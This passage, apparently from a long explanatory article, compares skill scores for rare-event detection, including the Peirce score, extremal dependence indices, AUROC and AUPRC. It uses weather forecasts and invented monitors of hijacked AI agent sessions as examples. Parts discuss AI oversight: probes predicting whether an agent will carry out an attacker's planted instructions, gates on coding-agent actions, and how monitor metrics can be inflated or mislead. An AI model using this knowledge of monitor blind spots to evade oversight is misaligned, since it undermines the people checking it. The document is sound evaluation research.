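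This test makes the Heidke score's weighting of misses and false alarms look more equal than it is. On Finley's table, turning one miss into a hit raises the Heidke score by 0.011, while turning one false alarm into a correct rejection raises it by 0.003, so a miss counts about four times as much as a false alarm. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the Heidke score gives the right incentive for rare events, though they still mark it as having no weights. Under the Peirce score, the ratio is 54 to 1. Which ratio is more accurate depends on how much harm a missed tornado and a needless warning do, which neither formula includes.

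The choice of skill score can change how often a forecaster warns. Ebert and Milne reexamine a method that forecasts avalanches by finding the past days most like today and warning if at least k of them had an avalanche. For Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. For Scottish data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. A forecaster who used the Heidke score to choose k would therefore warn less often and miss more avalanches than one who used the Peirce score.

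Ebert and Milne's survey does not mention the extremal dependence indices, which Ferro and Stephenson had proposed a decade earlier and which use the logarithms of H and F. At least one of these, the extremal dependence index, seems to meet all three requirements. It gives random warnings a score of zero, depends only on H and F, and gives a higher score to the forecaster with fewer misses in Ebert and Milne's example (0.92 against 0.80). So their argument counts against F1 and the Heidke score, but the Peirce score is not the only remaining candidate.

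### Nine thousand false alarms

Suppose a developer improves the monitor so that it flags 0.1% of innocent sessions instead of 1% and still catches 800 of the 1,000 hijackings in a million sessions.

| | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 44.5% |
| Critical success index | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Gilbert | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Heidke | 0.13 | 0.57 |
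| Peirce | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Odds ratio | 396 | 3,996 |

The security team has 8,991 fewer false alarms to check, and nearly half of its alerts are now real, but the Peirce score rises by only 0.009.

The Peirce score does rise, so the improved monitor ranks above the original. But if another developer left the false-alarm rate at 1% and raised the hit rate to 81%, that monitor would score 0.800 and rank above both. It would catch ten more hijackings than the improved monitor, but with ten times as many false alarms.

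A defender of the Peirce score could argue that this order is right. With 999 innocent sessions for every hijacked one, one hit counts as much as avoiding 999 false alarms, so the 8,991 avoided alarms are worth nine hits. If a missed hijacking could end in catastrophe, nine misses may well matter more than several thousand checks. Ebert and Milne call the heavier penalty for misses a feature rather than a defect. They concede that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, but they consider how many is too many a separate question, which depends on the event and on whether people keep trusting the forecaster.

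A formula in *Predictability and economic value* shows when the reply works. It measures how much money a warning system saves its users compared with knowing only the base rate, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save. Let α be the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Then

value = [min(α, π) − Fα(1 − π) + Hπ(1 − α) − π] / [min(α, π) − απ].

When α = π, this reduces to H − F, which is the Peirce score. The Peirce score is therefore the value of the warnings to someone whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate.

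| Cost of a check, as a share of the loss it prevents | Value of original monitor | Value of improved monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 10% | −0.31 | 0.69 |

A team in the bottom row would be better off with no monitor than with the original one, because checking its alerts costs more than the hijackings it prevents would have cost. If a check cost only 0.01% of the loss, the team should ignore both monitors and check every session.

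The reply therefore holds for users whose costs are close to those in the top row, but it can't justify the Peirce score for everyone. The weight on a miss depends on the base rate, not on the harm. If hijackings became ten times as common and each did the same damage, a hit would count as much as 99 avoided false alarms instead of 999. Ebert and Milne notice this problem with severe events that are very common, for which they say the weighting would become a liability.

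They also describe their subject as the quality of forecasts, meaning how well the forecasts fit what happened, and set aside the forecasts' value to users. That could justify leaving the team's workload out of a skill score, except that they weight misses more heavily because misses have worse consequences. If consequences count, the work of doing 9,000 checks should count too.

### How many warnings the Peirce score calls for

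A forecaster with reliable probabilities gets the best expected Peirce score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) by warning whenever a case's risk is above the base rate π. Among n cases, warning about one with probability q adds an expected q/(nπ) to the hit rate and (1 − q)/(n(1 − π)) to the false-alarm rate. The increase in the hit rate is larger whenever q is above π. At a base rate of 0.1%, this rule means warning about cases that are 99.8% likely to be harmless.

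*Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) notes that forecasters can raise the Peirce score by overforecasting, though adding warnings at random lowers it. To raise the score, the extra warnings have to go to cases with above-average risk.

Baggio and Muzy (*Forecasting rare exceedance events*, 2026) use the Peirce score as their main yes/no measure for forecasts of strong wind and heavy rain in southeastern France. They cite Ebert and Milne, and put the Heidke score and critical success index in an appendix because both depend on how common the event is. They also analyse a simple model where the weather is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed. If a forecaster in this model knows the true probabilities and warns whenever the risk is above average, the Peirce score rises towards 1 as events become rarer.

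This exception to the usual degeneration requires a very large number of warnings. If the predictable part and the noise vary equally and the event has a base rate of 0.1%, the forecaster warns on about 10% of occasions. Those warnings catch about 93% of events, for a Peirce score of 0.83, but the forecaster issues about a hundred warnings for every event, and fewer than 1% of them come true. Stephenson and colleagues had assumed that the number of warnings per event stays bounded and considered systems that break this assumption unrealistic.

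Medical researchers call the Peirce score Youden's J. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) uses J to score models that check each action a coding agent proposes against 23 rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data, and can stop the action to ask the user. Beno chose J because it does not depend directly on how often the rules are broken.

Two of the models, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.13, had almost the same J, at 0.963 and 0.966, but the first interrupted 39 of 252 harmless actions and the second only 9. Their false-alarm rates were 1.26% and 0.82%, a small gap compared with hit rates of about 97%. J also obscured the difference because Beno calculated it over separate judgements of each rule, whereas a user is interrupted if any of the 23 rules gives a false alarm. He advises developers to measure interruptions per action.

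## Extremal dependence indices

As events become rarer, most scores for yes/no warnings fall towards zero for good and mediocre forecasters alike. But hits become rare much faster for some forecasters than for others. Stephenson and colleagues based a score on how fast this happens, so that it settles at a different value for each forecaster instead of falling to zero. Another group proposed a new version to fix its faults, and Stephenson and Ferro later proposed two more.

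### How fast the hits disappear

When an evaluator makes an event rarer by raising a threshold, such as the amount of rain that counts, the hit rate usually ends up following a power law:

H ≈ κπ^δ,

where π is the base rate, κ is a constant and the exponent δ sets how quickly the hit rate decays. Hits make up a share πH of all cases, so that share falls in proportion to π^(1 + δ).

Random warnings issued as often as events occur have a hit rate of π, so their δ is 1. A forecaster who never misses has a δ of 0. The table also includes two forecasters from the Eskdalemuir rainfall data. The persistence forecaster predicts the same rainfall as in the previous six hours.

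| Forecaster | δ | Fall in hit rate when events become ten times rarer | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | none | 1 |
| Met Office | 0.21 | 38% | 0.65 |
| Persistence | 0.48 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Random | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The last column is the extreme dependency score (EDS), which Stephenson and colleagues took from a 1999 measure of how strongly the extremes of two quantities go together:

EDS = (ln π − ln H) / (ln π + ln H).

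If H is exactly π^δ, then ln H is δ ln π, so the logarithm of the base rate cancels and the EDS is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). The forecaster in the previous section with a hit rate of π^0.25 therefore has an EDS of 0.6 at every base rate, while its Peirce score shrinks towards zero as the base rate falls.

The constant κ does not affect the limit, because ln κ stays fixed while ln π keeps growing in magnitude. But logarithms grow slowly, so κ can still matter at very low base rates. Suppose another forecaster has a hit rate of 0.3π^0.1. Its EDS approaches 0.82 in the limit but is only 0.57 at a base rate of 0.1% and 0.68 at one in a million. This forecaster has the better exponent but catches fewer events than the one with π^0.25 until the base rate drops below about one in 3,000. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that anyone interested in a particular base rate needs κ as well as the exponent,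 and they point to a statistical model by Ferro that estimates both.

### Matching warnings to events

The EDS doesn't count false alarms. If the base rate is 0.1%, someone who warns at random on 10% of occasions has a hit rate of 10% and an EDS of 0.5, and someone who always warns gets a perfect score of 1.

Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend calculating the EDS only after recalibrating the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events. For rainfall with a base rate of 1%, the evaluator counts the wettest 1% of observations as events and the wettest 1% of forecasts as warnings, even if the two thresholds differ in millimetres. Random warnings then score zero in large samples, and under fairly weak assumptions the EDS approaches a meaningful limit as events become rarer. Without recalibration, the limit also depends on how the ratio of warnings to events changes.

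But recalibration sets the threshold using the number of events that occurred, which no forecaster knows in advance. The recalibrated score therefore measures how well the forecasts could have separated events from non-events, not how good the actual warnings were. Ferro and Stephenson suggest also reporting the original ratio of warnings to events.

Recalibration also requires forecasts on a graded scale. The invented monitor issues 10,790 alerts for 1,000 hijackings, and its developer could recalibrate it by raising the threshold until only 1,000 alerts remained. Finley published only a yes or no for each district, so nobody can recalibrate his tornado forecasts.

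### Two faults and a partial repair

Ferro and Stephenson use invented sets of 1,000 forecasts to show that the score depends on the base rate. The table also includes three newer scores, SEDS, EDI and SEDI.

| | π | H | F | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| More events, same H and F | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
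| More events, and warnings to match | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The system distinguishes events from non-events equally well in the top two rows, but its EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34 because events are more common in the second. An evaluator who saw only the EDS would think the system had got much worse.

Forecasters can also inflate their EDS by warning too often. A false alarm barely lowers the score and a hit raises it, so a forecaster who gives an event any chance of happening improves their expected EDS by warning.

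Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, wanted a score that would work without recalibration. They were checking how much of each box of air in a weather model contained cloud. The answer is zero about 80% of the time, which leaves little to rank. Their symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS) brings in w, the share of cases that received a warning:

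SEDS = (ln w − ln H) / (ln π + ln H).

They illustrate it with 15 forecasts, in which cloud occurred three times and the model predicted it five times. Chance would produce one hit on average, which gives an EDS of 0.19 but a SEDS of 0. If the model correctly predicts all three clouds, the EDS is a perfect 1 despite the two false alarms, while the SEDS is 0.68.

Hogan and colleagues were right that their score doesn't vanish for rare events, but it does depend on how often the event occurs, which they said it did not. In Ferro and Stephenson's example, it falls from 0.59 to 0.56 when the base rate changes and H and F stay the same. The score has a meaningful limit only if the ratio of warnings to events approaches a fixed value as events become rarer.

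### EDI and SEDI

Ferro and Stephenson removed the base rate from the formula altogether. Once warnings are as frequent as events, the false-alarm rate is F = π(1 − H)/(1 − π), which gets close to π as both π and H shrink. They replaced π with F in the EDS to get the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The symmetric extremal dependence index also brings in 1 − F and 1 − H, the shares of non-events and events that received no warning:

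SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[HF(1 − H)(1 − F)].

"Symmetric" in SEDI means that the score stays the same if an evaluator swaps the labels "event" and "no event", whereas in SEDS it means that the score stays the same if the evaluator swaps the counts of misses and false alarms. The numerator of SEDI is the logarithm of the odds ratio with its sign reversed, so SEDI is a rescaled odds ratio that always lies between −1 and 1.

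Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 0.549, and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 0.026. His EDI is therefore

(−3.643 + 0.600) / (−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72,

and his SEDI is 0.75. The invented monitor, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.01, has an EDI of 0.91 and a SEDI of 0.93. All four figures describe the warnings as issued, without recalibration.

Ferro and Stephenson claim several advantages for the two indices.

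**They do not degenerate.** After recalibration, both have the same limit as the EDS. This table follows the forecaster with a hit rate of π^0.25, who issues one warning per event:

| Base rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EDI | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SEDI | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

**They are base-rate independent.** Both contain only H and F, so they stay at 0.67 and 0.71 when events become more common and nothing else changes. Recalibration partly undoes this advantage, because issuing more warnings to match the larger number of events changes H and F, and usually the index too. A detector keeps the same EDI at every threshold only if its hit rate follows the curve F^((1 − EDI)/(1 + EDI)). If the invented monitor followed that curve, raising its threshold until it gave 1,000 alerts would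 leave 677 hits and 323 false alarms, though a real monitor might do better or worse.

**Random warnings score zero** because they flag the same share of events and non-events, which makes H equal to F and the numerator of each formula zero. This holds only approximately in small samples. A positive score means the warnings did better than chance.

**They are harder to game.** Ferro and Stephenson prove that cancelling warnings at random raises the EDI only if it was already negative. Numerical experiments suggest the same for SEDI, though they did not prove it. For the invented monitor at a base rate of 0.1%, one more alert raises the expected EDI only if that session's risk is above about 0.39%, compared with 0.1% for the Peirce score. One extra hit therefore makes up for about 257 extra false alarms under the EDI and 999 under the Peirce score.

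That difference reverses a ranking from the previous section. Cutting the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its EDI from 0.908 to 0.937, while raising its hit rate from 80% to 81% brings it only to 0.912. The Peirce score, which Ebert and Milne defend as the only adequate skill score for rare and severe events, is slightly higher with the improved hit rate than with the reduced false-alarm rate.

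But without recalibration, the EDI can seriously overrate a monitor that flags too many sessions. Suppose a monitor catches 999 of 1,000 hijackings by flagging half of all sessions. Its EDI is 0.997, far above the 0.908 of the monitor that flags about 1% of sessions. This happens because the logarithm of a hit rate close to 1 is close to zero, so the EDI approaches 1 almost regardless of the false-alarm rate. SEDI ranks the two monitors more sensibly, with 0.83 for the one that flags half of all sessions and 0.93 for the other. An evaluator who can't recalibrate should therefore prefer SEDI and report the ratio of warnings to events alongside it.

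### Tests on rain, wind and floods

The main test used the 6,266 pairs of forecasts and observations from Eskdalemuir. The raw forecasts predicted light rain about 20% too often and amounts above 4 mm about 10% too rarely. After recalibration, the EDS leveled off near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence before the threshold reached 5 mm. The Met Office also had higher Peirce and Gilbert scores, but both scores shrank so much at high thresholds that the gap was hard to see. Ferro and Stephenson found that EDI and SEDI converged to the same limit as the EDS.

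This is good evidence that the indices level off for fairly rare rain at one Scottish observatory. The lowest base rate in Ferro and Stephenson's comparison was 1%, or about 63 events, and at that rate their formula gives the EDS a standard error of about 0.05. The test cannot show that the same exponent would hold for one-in-a-million events.

In a later study, *Verification of extreme weather events*, Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) found that SEDI kept falling as events became more extreme, and fell faster above the 95th percentile. They evaluated European forecasts of wind, rain and temperature at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each season, they shifted the forecast threshold until misses equalled false alarms, and they described the result as potential rather than actual skill. They concluded that skill drops considerably when the weather is outside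 the forecasting system's "comfort zone".

Some of that fall would happen even if the exponent never changed. The forecaster with a hit rate of π^0.25 has a SEDI of 0.76 at the 80th percentile, 0.69 at the 95th and 0.66 at the 98th. Its SEDI therefore drops by about 0.005 per percentile between the 80th and 95th, and by about 0.010 per percentile between the 95th and 98th. A steeper fall at the extremes is weak evidence of a comfort zone unless it exceeds what the power law predicts. Magnusson and colleagues mostly stopped at the 98th percentile, which is exceeded about one day in fifty, because they had too few cases beyond it for robust results.

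The same caution applies to *Hapi* (2026), which presents an AI model for forecasting river floods. Three days ahead, the model's SEDI was 0.931 for floods that occur about every 1.5 years and 0.724 for those that occur about once a century. The model had a higher SEDI than both an established flood forecasting system and persistence in 18 of 21 comparisons. Persistence had the highest SEDI in the other three, which were forecasts one day ahead of floods expected every 20, 50 and 100 years. In the 100-year comparison, persistence caught more floods than the model, but a smaller share of its warnings came true. *Hapi* also reports precision and hit rates, which show this trade-off that SEDI alone would have hidden.

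*PARDIG* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite observations, similarly reports SEDI together with the ratio of predicted to observed events. Its SEDI stayed above 0.55 for rain of up to 25 mm an hour.

Forecasters have started to use the indices for common events too. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) tested several yes/no scores at the Croatian weather service, using theoretical tables and wind forecasts from two similar versions of a weather model. The EDI assessed forecasts consistently for both rare and frequent winds, although they had not expected it to do well beyond rare events. They add that it has some of the known limitations of yes/no scores. The study supports using one index across a wide range of base rates, but provides little evidence about extremely rare events.

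Published SEDI values may not be comparable, because researchers do not always use the same formula. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) uses the name SEDI for the share of extreme water levels that the model also predicted to be extreme. This is a hit rate, so false alarms do not lower it.

### A handful of events

With very few events, the indices can fail. EDI is undefined if there are no hits or no false alarms, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells in the table is empty. If there are no misses but at least one false alarm and one correct rejection, EDI is exactly 1 whatever the false-alarm rate.

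If three hijackings occur while the invented monitor is running, it has a 51% chance of catching all three and getting a perfect EDI. The monitor that flags half of all sessions would almost certainly get a perfect EDI too. With only one hijacking, the EDI is 1 if the monitor catches it and undefined if it doesn't.

This also makes the EDI a bad tool for choosing a threshold. A developer could get an EDI of 1 on almost any test set by lowering the threshold until the detector catches every event.

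Even when every cell contains something, the estimates are imprecise. For recalibrated forecasts, Ferro and Stephenson estimate the standard error of the EDI as

2|ln F + H ln H/(1 − H)| / [H(ln F + ln H)²] × √(H(1 − H)/(πn)).

πn is the number of events, so collecting more uneventful cases hardly narrows the interval. A detector that catches half of all events at a base rate of 0.1%, and issues as many alerts as there are events, has an EDI of 0.83. With 100 events, the 95% interval is about 0.78 to 0.88. With ten events, which would take about 10,000 cases to collect, it is 0.68 to 0.98. The formula treats the cases as independent and approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, so the ten-event interval, which rests on only five hits, is unreliable.

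In *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021) write that Ferro and Stephenson did not fully work out how their estimators converge. Legrand and her coauthors also say the EDS formula is hard to explain to practitioners, and they prefer a version of the critical success index.

They show that the ordinary critical success index can tend to zero even for a forecaster who knows the predictable part of an outcome exactly. This happens when the unpredictable part produces extremes much more often than the predictable part. They therefore restrict the comparison to cases where both the forecast and the outcome are already fairly extreme. The restricted index is easier to interpret than the EDI, but someone has to decide what counts as fairly extreme.

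### Applying the indices to AI failures

A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no study that used any of these indices to evaluate detectors of AI failures. The closest use was in *Joint Forecasting of Extreme Events through Dual-Stage Cascade Reservoir Computing* (2026), which describes a detector of early signs that a measured quantity is about to cross a set level. Its developers chose the alert threshold that gave the highest SEDI on a validation set. A developer of an AI monitor could do the same, but the chosen threshold would not reflect how bad a false alarm or a missed failure would be.

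The indices also don't measure what share of alerts will be real, which a security team needs to know. The invented monitor has an EDI of 0.91 both at a base rate of 0.1%, where 7.4% of its alerts are real, and on a test set in which half the sessions are hijacked, where 98.8% are real.

Extremal dependence indices also ignore how far a stated probability is above or below the warning threshold. If the threshold is 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as warnings, and forecasts of 0.001% and 49% both count as no warning. An expert survey in which every answer is below 1% would contain no warnings unless the evaluator chose a much lower threshold.

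A more basic difficulty is that the argument for a meaningful limit requires a scale along which events can become rarer, such as millimetres of rainfall or deaths in an epidemic. A developer might order hijackings by the money stolen or the number of accounts compromised, but loss of control has no obvious equivalent. Without such a scale, an evaluator can still calculate EDI or SEDI at one base rate and compare two detectors on the same cases, but has no exponent to estimate and no basis for predicting how either detector would perform on rarer failures.

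The detector's score should also rise with severity. At Eskdalemuir, forecasts and observations were both in millimetres, so a higher forecast meant that more rain was likely. A monitor for AI agents usually scores how suspicious a session looks, which may have little to do with how much damage it will cause. Its hit rate could then stay constant as the evaluator narrows the events to more damaging hijackings, or fall sharply if the most capable attackers are also the best at looking innocent.

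Even with a good scale, a small error in the exponent can produce a large error when the hit rate is extrapolated to much rarer events. An EDS of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.05 is compatible with values from 0.55 to 0.75, or exponents from about 0.29 down to 0.14. If the power law held from a base rate of 1% to one in a million, the hit rate would fall by a factor of about 15 with the larger exponent and about 4 with the smaller. If catastrophic failures have different causes from the mild ones a developer can count, the hit rate may not follow the same power law.

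## ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Scores for yes/no warnings describe a detector at one threshold, but developers often want to compare two detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. They usually draw a curve through each detector's results at every threshold and report the area under it.

### Two curves from ten sessions

Suppose a monitor scores ten sessions, three of which attackers have hijacked. Sorted from most to least suspicious, the hijacked sessions come 1st, 3rd and 7th. Lowering the threshold by one session at a time gives these results:

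| Alerts | Newest alert | Hit rate (recall) | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hijacked | 1/3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | innocent | 1/3 | 1/7 | 50% |
| 3 | hijacked | 2/3 | 1/7 | 67% |
| 4 | innocent | 2/3 | 2/7 | 50% |
| 5 | innocent | 2/3 | 3/7 | 40% |
| 6 | innocent | 2/3 | 4/7 | 33% |
| 7 | hijacked | 1 | 4/7 | 43% |
| 8 | innocent | 1 | 5/7 | 38% |
| 9 | innocent | 1 | 6/7 | 33% |
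| 10 | innocent | 1 | 1 | 30% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate. The ROC curve never falls, but the precision-recall curve zigzags because precision drops with each false alarm and rises with each hit.

The area under the ROC curve is the AUROC from earlier, the chance that a randomly chosen event outranks a randomly chosen non-event. Pairing each of the 3 hijacked sessions with each of the 7 innocent ones gives 21 pairs. The top hijacked session outranks all seven innocent ones, the next outranks six and the last outranks three, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. Random scores get 0.5 on average.

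The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over recall. The simplest version, average precision, averages the precision at each hit, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/7)/3 = 0.70 here. Random scores get an AUPRC close to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for these ten sessions, where the base rate is 0.3, but it would be 300 times the chance level at a base rate of 0.1%.

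For a given set of cases, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, as *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes, except where recall is zero. Anyone who knows the base rate can convert one curve into the other, so the choice between them matters mostly when someone reduces the curve to a single number.

The areas under both curves depend only on how the forecasts rank the cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that dividing every forecast of a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, even though doctors would then advise women at extremely high risk against surgery.

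AUROC can reward a dishonest ranking. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives an example with four cases. There is a 1/2 chance that events occur in both of the first two cases, a 7/16 chance that the only event is in the third, and a 1/16 chance that the only event is in the fourth. Ranking the cases by their true probabilities gives an expected AUROC of 31/48, but moving the third case to the top raises it to 33/48. This happens because AUROC gives each of two events that occur together half the weight of an event that occurs alone. Byrne proves that a dishonest ranking cannot raise expected AUROC if the cases are independent or the number of events is known in advance, but hijackings that come in runs meet neither condition.

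### A high AUROC with no hits

Two hypothetical monitors each rank a million sessions, 1,000 of them hijacked. Monitor A ranks every hijacked session below 5% of the benign sessions and above the other 95%. Monitor B ranks 800 of the hijacked sessions at the top and scatters the other 200 at random through the rest of the ranking.

Monitor A has a higher AUROC than Monitor B, 0.95 against 0.90, but a security team following Monitor A's alerts would check 49,950 normal sessions before finding a hijacking. Monitor B's first 800 alerts would all be actual hijackings.

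This happens because AUROC weights every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% equally. A rate of 10% would mean 99,900 false alarms here, which hardly any team could check, but 90% of the curve's width lies beyond that point. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly points out that many false alarms barely change the false-alarm rate when there are so many non-events.

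One remedy is to measure only the left end of the curve. Let A be the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and α. The standardized partial area is

½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)],

which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect detection. A simpler remedy is to report recall at one fixed false-alarm rate.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Partial area up to 10% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
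| Partial area up to 1% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% | 0% | 80% |
| AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Monitor A still scores 0.74 with a limit of 10%, because it detects every hijacking once the false-alarm rate passes 5%. A partial area only helps if its limit is close to the false-alarm rate the team can tolerate.

Real monitors can fail in the same way. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One probe was meant to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instructions, and the agent attempted each task ten times. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. Gao labels this result as having too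 little data because the plan required at least 40 such tasks. In two other tests, on high-stakes inputs and on refusals, probes combined with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but recalls of only 64% and 72% at the 5% setting.

### How low the false-alarm rate must be

If a team can check B alerts among n cases, the hits and false alarms together must not exceed B. The false-alarm rate can therefore be at most

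F = (B/n − πH) / (1 − π).

For a million sessions with 1,000 hijackings, of which the monitor catches 800:

| Alerts the team can check | Highest false-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,800 | 1% | 7% |
| 1,800 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 900 | 0.01% | 89% |

A team that can check only 500 alerts has to raise the detector's threshold and catch fewer hijackings. If a team can check B alerts across n sessions and there are far fewer than B hijackings, nearly all the checks go to false alarms, and the false positive rate can be at most roughly B/n. With 100 checks per million sessions, that limit is 0.01%.

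*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues for judging safety detectors at very low false-alarm rates and cites a convention in privacy research of using rates below 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

The team also has to measure the false-alarm rate on the unit it checks, whether that is a step or a whole session. If a monitor scores each step and has a 5% false-alarm rate per step, an innocent session of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent. Gao uses this example to show that a good result on single steps is weak evidence of a good result on whole sessions. To keep the rate at 0.1% per ten-step session, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.01% per step.

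Measuring such low rates takes many innocent cases. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent innocent cases, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above α is at most (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 cases to guarantee a rate of at most 5%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent innocent cases, too few to guarantee even 10%. The guarantee holds only if innocent cases in real use resemble those in the sample, and it doesn't cover how many events the detector will catch.

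### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when events are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate the reasoning with a classifier that has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Its precision is 60% on ten events and ten non-events, but 33% on five events and fifteen non-events. The point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases, so a reader could miss that most alerts in the second are false. They add that people who check only the top-ranked cases need to know how well the classifier performs on those cases. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the recommendation for data that include credit card transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent.

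These are good reasons to look at precision, but they do not establish that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better way to choose between detectors. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to refute that claim in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made or repeated it. Of these, 167 gave no citation for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that do not contain it.

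Their first theorem writes the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each event in turn, and let F be the false-alarm rate there and A the share of all cases that get an alert. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F,

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F/A.

Few cases have been flagged near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) much more than false alarms further down. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) weights all false alarms equally.

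The ten sessions show the difference. Two innocent sessions sit directly above hijacked ones, at ranks 2 and 6. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC by 1/21, or 0.048. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 raises the average precision by 0.111, but swapping ranks 6 and 7 raises it by only 0.024. In general, correcting a mistake at ranks r and r + 1 raises average precision in proportion to

k / [r(r + 1)],

where k is the number of events ranked at r + 1 or above.

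Correcting the higher mistake usually raises AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions because k, the number of hijacked sessions down to that point, grows further down the list. If four innocent sessions come first, followed by three hijacked, one innocent and one hijacked, correcting the lower mistake gains slightly more (4/72 against 1/20). Such exceptions need a dense run of events, which is unlikely when events are rare.

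When cases come from groups with different base rates, those from the group where events are more common tend to get the highest scores. Because AUPRC emphasizes the top of the ranking, improving the ranking within that group raises it most. McDermott and colleagues prove that if forecasts for the group with the lower base rate are reliable and events in that group are rare enough, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves only cases from the other group.

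They also simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the overall score. Choosing by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both groups' rankings about equally. In a second version, they picked the best of several random reshufflings at each step, and choosing by AUPRC made the ranking in the 1% group worse. The 1% group had only about two events per data set in the first version and one in the second, but they ran each version on 20 data sets. On four real data sets, the effect was weak or mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and larger where the base rates differed more.

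This bias could be serious for catastrophic AI failures. If attempts at fraud are common and attempts to build biological weapons are rare, a developer who picks a misuse detector by its overall AUPRC may end up with one that is better at catching fraud but worse at catching weapons attempts. Measuring recall separately for each kind of misuse avoids this.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and ranking mistakes near the top won't matter. This advice assumes there are enough people to check every alert. A team monitoring a million sessions may consider a miss disastrous but be able to check only the top 1,000. Correcting a ranking mistake at rank 500,000 doesn't change which sessions the team checks, but it raises AUROC as much as moving a hijacking from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000.

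They accept AUPRC where only the top cases receive attention and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive drug tests. Even there, it is an imperfect guide. Suppose about half of the top 1,000 sessions are hijacked and the team checks all 1,000. Moving a hijacking from rank 11 to rank 10 doesn't change what the team finds, while moving one from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000 lets the team catch it. Yet average precision rises about 100 times as much for the first move. The share of hijackings that land in the top 1,000 directly measures what this team needs.

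### A monitor for cyber misuse

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI tested the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), which is designed to detect people using a language model to carry out cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares the ICP with other probes and with three language models prompted to rate the text for harm. One test used isolated requests, 1,000 harmful and 750 innocent. The last two columns use thresholds set beforehand to flag at most 1% of innocent sessions in a different data set.

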